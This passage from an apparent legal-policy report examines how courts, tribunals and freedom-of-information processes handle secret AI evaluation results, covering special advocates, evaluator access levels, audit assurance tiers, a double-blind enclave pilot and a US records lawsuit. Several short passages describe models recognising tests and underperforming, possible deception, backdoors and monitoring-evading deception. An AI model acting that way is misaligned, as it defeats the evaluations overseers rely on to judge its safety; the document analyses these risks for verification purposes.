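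Ouseley found that the special advocates' complaints about poor support had substance. Their support office had lacked lawyers, and training had almost stopped. In Northern Ireland, some special advocates had to make appointments to read secret material at government premises outside Belfast. Support in England and Wales improved after June 2018, but Ouseley thought conditions in Northern Ireland needed urgent attention.

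The special advocates also lacked access to earlier closed judgments. While Parliament was debating the Act, the government promised them a searchable database of summaries. They said they never had access to it during the five years under review, while government lawyers could cite closed judgments in court. This could matter a good deal in a new field such as AI, where a special advocate might not know that a judge had already explained, in a closed judgment, how to deal with unreliable test scores.

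Ouseley recommended better resources, clearer guidance from the courts and fuller annual reports. The government published its response in May 2024. The Ministry of Justice's 2026 report reflects two of his recommendations: it lists the individual cases and states that the courts had enough staff with high-level security clearance. But it lacks the annex Ouseley requested on the special advocates' resources, and it appeared a year after the period it covers.

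### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

The special advocates' support office is part of the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers in these cases. The office is supposed to work independently. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that separation in 2011, but an incident in January 2026 gave special advocates good reason to.

Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantanamo detainee who alleges that British intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture. She had kept secret files from a similar case that the government had settled, and used them to argue that the government should search for more documents. Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled in her favour on that issue in December 2025. Lawyers for the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) then pressed for the files' return. Toney asked to keep them until the next hearing and said she might apply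 to the judge. MI6's lawyers discussed reporting her to her professional regulator.

On 20 January, a government security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. About an hour later, while she was out, they searched the safe in her chambers, removed the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of them worked in the legal team representing her opponents.

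Chamberlain held that the entry was lawful because Toney's chambers had let the staff in, and he did not find that the intelligence officers had an improper motive for wanting the files back. The staff had sealed her notes in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the other side had read them. But Chamberlain said that there had never been any basis for suspecting her of misconduct, that it was "glaringly inappropriate" for somebody from the opposing team to look through her safe, and that the support office should have resisted.

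The government returned the files after a hearing in February, apologised for "a collective failure" and began drafting new rules. Chamberlain warned that the incident was likely to undermine excluded parties' confidence in closed procedures. An AI company excluded from the closed hearing would have to trust that its special advocate could challenge the government without suffering for it.

### MI5's false evidence in the BBC case

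Closed procedures also depend on government witnesses telling the truth. In early 2022, the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC broadcasting a programme about an MI5 informer accused of abusing his former partner. According to the Ministry of Justice, the government applied for a closed procedure on 7 February and the court made a declaration permitting it on 16 February. The judge later allowed the programme but barred the BBC from identifying the man.

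An MI5 witness had told the court that the agency had never broken its policy of neither confirming nor denying that the man was an informer, even when dealing with the BBC. This was false, because an MI5 officer had told the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone that the man worked for the agency while trying to persuade De Simone to drop a story. MI5 repeated the false account when the man's former partner took her complaint to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims against the intelligence agencies, and again when she went to the High Court.

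The BBC exposed the false evidence in February 2025, and MI5 apologised. An internal investigation and an external review both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the courts. In July 2025, three High Court judges, led by the Lady Chief Justice, found serious procedural deficiencies in these investigations and said they could not rely on the conclusions. They wanted a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of their powers, and left open the possibility of contempt of court proceedings.

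De Simone could contradict MI5 because he had taken part in the conversation. A special advocate with only MI5's account of it would have had little reason to doubt the witness. The courts' deference to the government on the harm from disclosure makes an error in such an account harder to catch, because a judge is unlikely to reject a plausible statement that nobody contradicts. In a dispute over an AI evaluation, the developer's engineers might be able to correct a false account of how the government had tested their model, but only if someone was allowed to tell them what the government had said.

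## What an outsider must see to verify an evaluation

Only someone independent who ran or watched the tests can be a witness to an AI evaluation in the way that Daniel De Simone, the reporter who contradicted MI5, was a witness in his case. An expert who reads the full, unredacted report learns how the testers describe their work and may notice a contradiction or a weak argument. To check the score, the expert also needs the test questions, the transcripts and usually the model.

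### Checking a score

A test result is weak evidence about a product if the developer released a different model from the one tested. Outside evaluators often receive early versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the same model can behave differently after release if the developer changes its filters, standing instructions or tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift and suggests that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model in public use.

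The expert also has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that results from prompting alone depend heavily on the techniques the evaluator tries. Testers are also often short of time. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rushed testing usually misses abilities, but it can also exaggerate them, because nobody has time to repeat a surprising result. The expert would want to know which tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they had a version without the usual training to refuse.

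Models score higher on tests whose questions have leaked. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and later work showing that the inflation grows with model size and the amount of leaked material. A table of scores would not have revealed that Astra had recalled an old browser flaw instead of finding the intended one. The US standards agency NIST keeps the data for a new series of voluntary AI tests in a separate environment to reduce the risk of leaks, although the first tasks concern image analysis, not dangerous capabilities.

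Repeating a test shows how much of the score was luck. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow the range. The expert also needs the scoring rules, since a score can depend on how the testers count refusals, as Astra's did. It helps to know which results the developer left out. Trask and colleagues cite a company that privately tried 27 variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one.

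Researchers reported in 2026 that recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, and that a model may underperform without disclosing this in its output. Charnock and colleagues mention Apollo's concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have reflected its awareness of the test. Evaluators can change features of the test and see whether the behaviour changes, as the AI Security Institute did with the same model.

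Outside auditors can also examine the model's internal activity, if the developer lets them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that most outside testing amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". One alternative they describe is to add a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity and measure how its answers change. An auditor could in principle use this method to suppress any pattern associated with recognising a test, then check whether the score rises.

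An evaluator can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct score. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one part of a company's work as representative of the whole. The public product may be well controlled while staff use a riskier version internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may do harm once connected to other software. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the score depends mostly on reasoning, so it is the check that a careful reader of an unredacted report can do best, but the reader still has to know what else the company is running.

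### How much access an evaluator gets

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it and how long the evaluator has.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator can send prompts, read the model's answers and reasoning, switch off the filters, and try versions without refusal training. The developer supplies basic information, including assertions about its own test results, and gives the evaluator at least 20 business days. The evaluator can then find obvious dangers and offer basic assurance, but cannot rule out a hidden ability, because no set of prompts covers everything a user might type.

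Access Level 2 also lets the evaluator train the model further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The evaluator sees the probability the model gives to each possible next word, so it needs fewer runs to reach a precise estimate. The developer also describes its own testing methods in detail. This access gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do, but the evaluator still sees little of how the model produces its answers.

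At Access Level 3, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal activity and read the developer's full internal reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues think this would give the most accurate results and the best chance of catching deliberate underperformance. Their evidence comes from models that anyone can download. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this level of access on a closed model.

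If a court ordered a developer to disclose its internal report and transcripts, the other side's expert would have some of the information in Access Level 3 but no access to the model. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. An expert with only the documents would be in an even worse position to find one.

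It is unclear how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues, relying on public information, found no company that appeared to have given them more than 20 business days. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given an evaluator more than five weeks. The longest period OpenAI reported for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers cannot tell from an evaluator's access how far to trust the result, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. These apply to audits of a whole company as well as its models.

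| Level | Typical length and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; prompting and some internal information | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger in this system | Abilities that need expert elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
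| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

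At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word. A claimant who thinks a developer was careless would want the second level, where auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. A claimant who accuses the developer of hiding something would need the third, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in promoting audits, but they are frank about what the lower levels cannot detect.

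Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second and several million a year for the others. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its systems. That risk matters more in a case like the California lawsuit, where the nonprofits want to stop future releases, than in a claim for damages, which concerns a model's past behavior.

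### The security risks of letting outsiders in

Developers have reasons to resist this much scrutiny. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the security risks. The study, written for RUSI with Google's support, drew on discussions with 39 experts. An outsider, or somebody who had hacked one, might steal the model, tamper with it, get round its safeguards or learn enough to build a similar one. Sensitive material might leak by accident. An attacker might steal an evaluator's login details or exploit access that should have ended. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

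Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. In their ratings, altering a model's internals was the most dangerous. Sending prompts and reading evaluation results were the least dangerous overall, although they rated evaluation results as a high risk for accidental exposure.

This is awkward for a court because a claim to public interest immunity would usually concern the evaluation report, but the access an expert needs to check the report may put the developer at much greater risk. The ratings are only indicative, and mainly concern attacks on the model. A transcript containing instructions for a weapon could endanger the public even if a thief could learn nothing from it about how the model worked.

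Many of the safeguards are ordinary security measures. The expert might use a login that expires and work through a restricted connection, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. Others can interfere with good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries, but a developer that reads the queries also learns the test questions.

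### The double-blind pilot

One way to avoid this conflict is to run the test where neither side can see the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had tried this with outside evaluators.

*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, reports that the evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Google held the weights and the code that runs the model, and OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the exchange. One evaluator, the auditing research institute AVERI, used prompts from a reserve set held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute,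 used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a computing environment whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

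The chip also calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a private key derived from the secret numbers. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one expected for the agreed program. Each side uploads its model or prompts only after making these checks.

A developer may not want to reveal all the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Under the design, a party may hide part of its code if that part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have chosen. In AVERI's test, the organization decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff judge them.

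The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components was too big a job, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and some of it fell outside the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running.

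An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that runs the computer, as long as that company does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. Google ran the computer and also owned the model, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The announcement's statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report supports.

Trask and colleagues reported no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. AVERI's test did not measure dangerous capabilities, although some prompts concerned weapons and cyberattacks. As MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains, the benchmark sorts a model's responses by whether they violate set guidelines. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still be capable of providing it. AVERI examined Gemini's answers but did not look inside the model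 for signs that it had recognised a test. Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to the public.

The new pilot was still an advance because it protected secrets that both sides cared about. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material (GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset). Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. Evaluating the largest models with this method will require many linked processors, which nobody has yet tried.

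### Who controls what evaluators publish

An evaluator may find a serious fault and be unable to publish it. According to the Future of Life Institute, in late 2025 people who tested models for Anthropic and xAI could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI required approval only for work done before release, so independent testers of a released model could publish without it. OpenAI also decided the final content of its system card, wrote its own summaries of the evaluators' findings, and asked the evaluators to confirm the facts. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers and collected their raw data, and its own experts then rated how serious the problems were.

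A developer can have good reasons to review an evaluator's report before publication. It may know that a sentence would expose an unpatched flaw, or that the evaluator has made a mistake. But it could also cut a criticism, and readers would not know why the text had changed. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. Anyone challenging an evaluation in court should therefore ask for the evaluator's contract, the earlier drafts and the developer's comments as well as the final version.

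An outsider can also read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on it. In October 2025, Anthropic released a redacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, which it judged very low but not negligible. METR, which had read the unredacted version, published a review in which it agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned parts of the argument. This gave readers an independent opinion on whether the conclusion followed from evidence they could not see. But METR could not confirm from the text alone that Anthropic had run its tests properly.

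### What a judge could order

English judges usually learn about technical matters from expert witnesses, whom the parties choose and pay. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert's evidence, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. Experts must state in their reports who carried out any test they rely on and whether they supervised it. An expert who had only read the developer's evaluation would have to say so.

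If one side has information that the other cannot reasonably get, the court can order that side to write it down and hand it over. In a dispute about an AI evaluation, this could produce a statement of which version of the model the testers used, what tools the model had and how the testers counted refusals.

The court can also make the parties share a single expert, who takes instructions from both, and can give directions about any experiments the expert wants to run. This is probably the best way to get a test rerun. In patent cases, a party that wants to prove something with an experiment done for the case must tell the other side what it hopes to establish and exactly how, and the other side can ask to watch a repeat. An enclave like the one in the Google pilot could let an expert use fresh questions without showing them to the developer.

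A judge who wants help understanding the evidence can appoint an assessor, a specialist who advises the court. Judges have long used experienced mariners as assessors in cases about collisions at sea. An assessor who had worked on AI evaluations might notice that a score depended on how the evaluation treated refusals, even if neither side had raised the point. But the parties cannot cross-examine an assessor, and they receive a copy of any written report. That would make it difficult to use one when the judge is privately reading documents to decide an immunity claim. California judges can appoint their own expert witnesses, so the judge in the nonprofits' lawsuit would not have to rely only on experts the two sides chose.

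In a judicial review, a rerun would seldom help, because a minister may lawfully have relied on a score that later proves wrong.

Public interest immunity would keep the original report out of the case, but it might not prevent a new test. An expert with access to the model could perhaps check the finding by running their own test, without reading the report. The government could claim immunity for the new results if they were just as hazardous to disclose, though probably not for a score alone.

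Courts must also keep the cost of expert evidence in proportion to the case, so a judge is more likely to order a rerun of one disputed test than a full audit. The rerun would need the original model, and developers replace their models quickly. A claimant who expects to dispute a score should therefore ask the court early to order the developer to preserve that version of the model, the test software and its settings.

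## Freedom-of-information disputes over AI testing records

Most people who want to read an AI evaluation are not involved in a lawsuit where they could ask for it. In the UK, they can instead use the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone, without giving a reason, ask a public authority for information it holds. The AI Security Institute falls under the Act because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Act does not apply to AI developers, but a request to DSIT can cover reports that developers have sent it.

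A successful request makes the information public. In litigation, a judge can let a few experts in a confidentiality ring read a dangerous document, but the Act has no equivalent, so whoever decides the request has to assume that hackers and hostile governments will read the answer. However, the requester doesn't have to show that a document would probably help their case, as a civil litigant may have to do before a judge will read it.

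### From a request to the tribunal

An authority normally has 20 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator (whose office is the ICO). The Commissioner can demand the withheld text, and a court can punish an authority that does not hand it over. But the Commissioner does not have to read all of it, and may decide from a sample or from the authority's explanation. The resulting decision notice can order disclosure.

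Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, usually a judge and two other members. The tribunal can review the facts and reach its own decision, so it goes further than a court does in a judicial review. It often needs to read the withheld material, which it cannot show the requester without disclosing the information in dispute. It therefore holds part of the hearing in closed session. In *Browning v Information Commissioner* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed tribunals to exclude the requester's lawyers as well.

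The closed session resembles a closed material procedure but usually has no special advocate, so the panel has to put the requester's questions to the witness itself, sometimes with help from the Commissioner's lawyer.

### Which exemptions could cover an evaluation

| Exemption | What it might cover | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| Security bodies (section 23) | Anything that came from, or relates to, MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
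| National security (section 24) | Working attacks, instructions for making a pathogen, hazardous transcripts | Yes |
| Government policy (section 35) | An evaluation that officials are using to develop a policy | Yes |
| Confidence (section 41) | Results or safeguards that a developer described in confidence | None in the Act, but the law of confidence has its own |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, and details that would help a developer's competitors | Yes |

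Where an exemption has a public interest test, the authority can withhold the information only if the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for disclosure. If the two are equally strong, the authority must disclose it, whereas the older judgments on public interest immunity conflict on this point.

National security is the most likely ground for withholding hazardous detail. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal summarised earlier rulings on section 24. Secrecy must be reasonably necessary to safeguard national security, but the authority does not have to prove that disclosure would do harm. Once the need for secrecy is established, only a compelling reason will normally outweigh it, and even a fairly unlikely harm can justify secrecy if the consequences would be serious enough. This would help a minister who wanted to withhold a biological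 evaluation, even though any particular reader is unlikely to build a weapon.

Section 23 could matter too, because GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre. If the Centre contributed to a cyber evaluation, its contribution would probably be exempt however strong the argument for releasing it.

The confidentiality exemption covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else. A developer's own report could qualify, but a score that the AI Security Institute measured itself might not. Even when information qualifies, a claim for breach of confidence fails if the public interest justifies disclosure, so the Commissioner still has to consider the public interest.

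Section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets directly, but trade secrets alone do not support a claim to public interest immunity. The difference makes sense because a court that refuses immunity can still restrict disclosure to a confidentiality ring, while a release under the Act would make the secret available to every competitor.

### Ministers' certificates and the veto

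A cabinet minister or the Attorney General can sign a certificate stating that national security requires an exemption under section 24. The certificate is conclusive on that point and can describe the information in general terms. A requester can appeal, but the tribunal can cancel the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. The public interest test still applies, so in principle the Commissioner could accept the certificate and order disclosure anyway.

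The Act also gives ministers a veto. Within 20 working days of a decision ordering a government department to disclose exempt information, a minister can sign a different certificate, stating that they have reasonable grounds for believing the department was entitled to refuse. This power looks much like the one judges took from ministers in *Conway v Rimmer*, except that Parliament granted this one expressly.

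The Supreme Court narrowed the veto in *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015). In 2005, Rob Evans, a journalist at the Guardian, asked seven departments for their correspondence with the Prince of Wales, now King Charles. They refused, and the Commissioner upheld the refusal. The Upper Tribunal then heard evidence and read the letters. In September 2012, it ordered the departments to release those in which the prince had lobbied for his causes. The Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, vetoed the order the next month because he thought secrecy served the public better.

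The Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the veto was unlawful. Lord Neuberger, with two other judges, said that a minister could not overrule a court merely because the minister took a different view of the same facts and arguments. A veto might still be valid if circumstances had changed or the tribunal had made a serious mistake. Lord Mance and Lady Hale allowed ministers slightly more freedom, but thought that Grieve had not justified departing from the tribunal's detailed findings. Lord Hughes dissented, saying that Parliament had plainly given ministers this power and the courts had to respect it. The government published the letters in May 2015.

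*Evans* would make it hard for a minister to block the release of an AI evaluation after a tribunal had read it and ordered disclosure. A real change in the danger might justify a veto, for example if officials learned that an attack described in the report also worked on newer systems. The government said in 2016 that it would use the veto only after a decision by the Commissioner. *Evans* applies with less force to those vetoes because the Commissioner is not a court.

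### What the Commissioner and the tribunal read

The British decision closest to a dispute over safety testing concerns AI tools for processing asylum applications. The Home Office refused a request for information about its evaluation of a pilot of these tools. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal on grounds of government policy and confidence, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). It is unclear from this published summary whether the Commissioner read the evaluation.

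The Home Office did not rely on national security. A department can therefore keep an AI evaluation secret even if it contains nothing that would help an attacker, as long as the evaluation is part of unfinished policy work or includes information that someone else gave in confidence. The ruling settled whether the Home Office could withhold its findings but did not decide whether the tools worked. An asylum seeker might have a strong interest in knowing how often the tools made mistakes.

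The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) of 11 November concerned DSIT, the AI Security Institute's department, but did not involve AI testing. In January 2025, a requester asked DSIT for reports on the 2024 general election that a contractor, Crisp Thinking, had written for a government team that monitors false information online. The department had deleted all but one under its document retention policy. It withheld the remaining report, which concerned suspected interference by a foreign state, and said it could not safely release even a redacted version.

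During the Commissioner's investigation, the department changed its mind and released the report with redactions. It also disclosed that the team had referred ten cases to social media companies in June 2024, a figure it had withheld on national security grounds. The Commissioner read the unredacted report, considered further confidential arguments from the department, and upheld the remaining redactions.

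The requester therefore got much more from the complaint than the final ruling suggests. The episode is also a reason to be sceptical when a department says that no part of a document is safe to release. The Commissioner assessed the redactions by asking what hostile states might learn about British monitoring. Answering that question does not require checking whether the contractor had correctly identified foreign interference.

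Edward Williams had less success with the Home Office. In June 2024, he asked for every report by its Extremism Analysis Unit and a list of their titles. There were 216 reports. The Commissioner received a sample of ten and upheld the Home Office's refusal to release anything.

The tribunal heard Williams's appeal in March 2026. Its three members read all 216 titles and the same ten reports. In a closed session, they questioned the official in charge, Anuj Mathew, partly on Williams's behalf. They then read Williams a gist of the session that they had agreed with the Home Office. He learned, for example, that Mathew had referred to particular titles to explain why older reports were still sensitive, but he was not told which titles.

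Williams won on only 26 titles, which the Home Office had already given him in 2019. The panel accepted that a complete list would show extremists what the unit had studied and where it had gaps. It gave weight to the department's expertise, but also said the risk was clear from reading the titles. It upheld the exemption for the reports as well, and thought that redacting everything sensitive would leave meaningless text.

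The panel read the titles, so it could check for itself how much the list revealed. Its check on the reports was weaker. Mathew's team had divided the subjects into groups, chosen reports at random within each, and then made some changes so that the sample covered the range. The method was reasonable, but the department picked the sample, and nobody outside government read the other 206 reports.

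A full list of the AI Security Institute's tests could raise the same problem, because it would reveal which dangers the Institute was not looking for. This argument for withholding would be weaker for subjects the Institute has already written about publicly. The Institute would also struggle to withhold a model's overall score on national security grounds after publishing similar scores for other models. It could much more easily withhold the transcripts behind the score.

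An authority cannot refuse a request just because the information contains errors, since the Act gives a right to whatever information the authority holds. If a requester already had evidence that an evaluation was badly wrong, this could strengthen the public interest in disclosure. But the panel, like a judge ruling on immunity, would probably not find the errors itself.

This route is also slow. Williams waited almost 22 months from his request to the tribunal's decision. The requester in the DSIT case waited almost ten months from the request to the Commissioner's decision, including about seven months after complaining to the Commissioner.

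### The secret American framework

In the United States, the main dispute is about the rules for government testing, not the results. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order told federal agencies to create a classified process for deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such models before release. Selected "trusted partners" could then have early access.

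Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The bureau used existing export-control powers that no government body had previously applied to an AI model. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the final version was complete. The official would not describe its contents, and said that although it was unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national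 security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentions two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark itself, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, while it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing who chooses the trusted partners.

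A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also asked the White House to publish the framework, and warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in it.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records under the US Freedom of Information Act from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) sought the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It also sought information about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse through which companies report cybersecurity flaws.

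If the group won everything it asked for, the public would learn how the government decides which models to review and who gets early access. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or for any model's results from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It argued that the records could be out of date within weeks because developers kept releasing new models, and that neither Congress nor the courts could oversee rules they had not seen. It also asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to hand over the records and a list of anything withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

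The government responded quickly at first. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that it had sent 132 pages by mid-September, but says the framework was revealed "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

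On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. In a letter on behalf of all four agencies, the office said it was withholding 30 records totalling 60 pages, and that no part of them could be released separately.

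### The index of withheld records

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which law professor Robert Vaughn sought the government's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The appeals court reasoned that Vaughn could hardly argue about documents only the government had read, and that judges could not be expected to search through them unaided. It required the government to itemise the documents and match each claim of secrecy to the text it covered.

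In the Thompson inquest, only the coroner could consider the schedule explaining the precise harm that disclosure would cause. A Vaughn index goes to the requester, who can look for gaps and contradictions. But the government writes the index and has to keep it vague enough not to reveal the secret.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index in detail. One record is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it, citing national security (Exemption 1), a secrecy provision in another statute (Exemption 3), and privileges that protect government deliberations and advice (Exemption 5).

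The government withheld another record, a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, as privileged. It identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The remaining 28 records (46 pages) are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government said the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists, so it also claimed the exemption for commercial information (Exemption 4).

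This list shows that the framework is only seven pages long. It includes no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. That could mean there are no written terms, or that the agencies did not search well enough.

The index also appears to contradict the White House official's description of the framework. On 3 August, three days after the date on the document, the official described it as unclassified, yet the government now says that releasing the withheld information could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 1 applies only if officials have properly classified the record. The official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the document later. American rules have allowed officials to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only under extra conditions, so a judge would want to know when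 any classification took place and who approved it.

The privilege claim also has problems. The protection for deliberations covers discussion before a decision, but not normally the policy an agency finally adopts. Sharing the framework with AI companies also makes it harder to describe as an internal document. The government has claimed a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final decisions. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington rejected the use of that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government. The commercial claim looks stronger, since a company could reasonably expect the government to keep its customer list private.

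### When an American judge reads the records

In a freedom-of-information case, the judge considers the agency's refusal afresh and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case against the Justice Department. The judge does not have to defer to the agency as an English court defers to a minister. But Exemption 1 has no public interest test, so the public's need to see the framework cannot override the exemption if officials have properly classified it.

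In 1973, the Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* that judges could not read disputed records in private to check whether officials had been right to classify them. In 1974, Congress expressly allowed judges to read disputed records in private, but did not require it. Judges usually begin with the index and sworn statements from officials, and in national security cases they give those statements substantial weight. If the explanation is specific and plausible, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith, judges often uphold the secrecy without reading the records.

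A judge is more likely to read the withheld records privately when the explanation for withholding them is vague, when the two sides disagree about what they contain, or when there are few enough to read easily. Protect Democracy could make a good case for private review because there are only 60 pages and the official's remark contradicts the claim that the framework is classified. It could also ask the judge to check whether any paragraphs could be released separately. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the index on 6 November.

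A judge who read the framework might find that officials had classified an ordinary administrative procedure, or that the document described the government's testing in enough detail to help someone evade the tests. Either finding would decide whether the document could stay secret, but the judge would not learn whether the classified benchmarks correctly identify dangerous models, because the lawsuit does not cover those benchmarks.

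## Regulators and institutes that can obtain the results

Several public bodies can obtain AI evaluation results without a lawsuit, but not all of them can compel developers to hand them over. The EU's AI Office can demand results and test models itself. The British and American testing institutes have technical staff but depend on developers' cooperation. California and New York can require reports but have no express power to run tests.

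| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it run its own tests? | What must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, under certain conditions | A list of the most advanced models, but no test results |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers must send it certain reports | No | A yearly summary of incidents from 2027, without company names |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Developers must send it certain reports from 2027 | No express power | An annual report |
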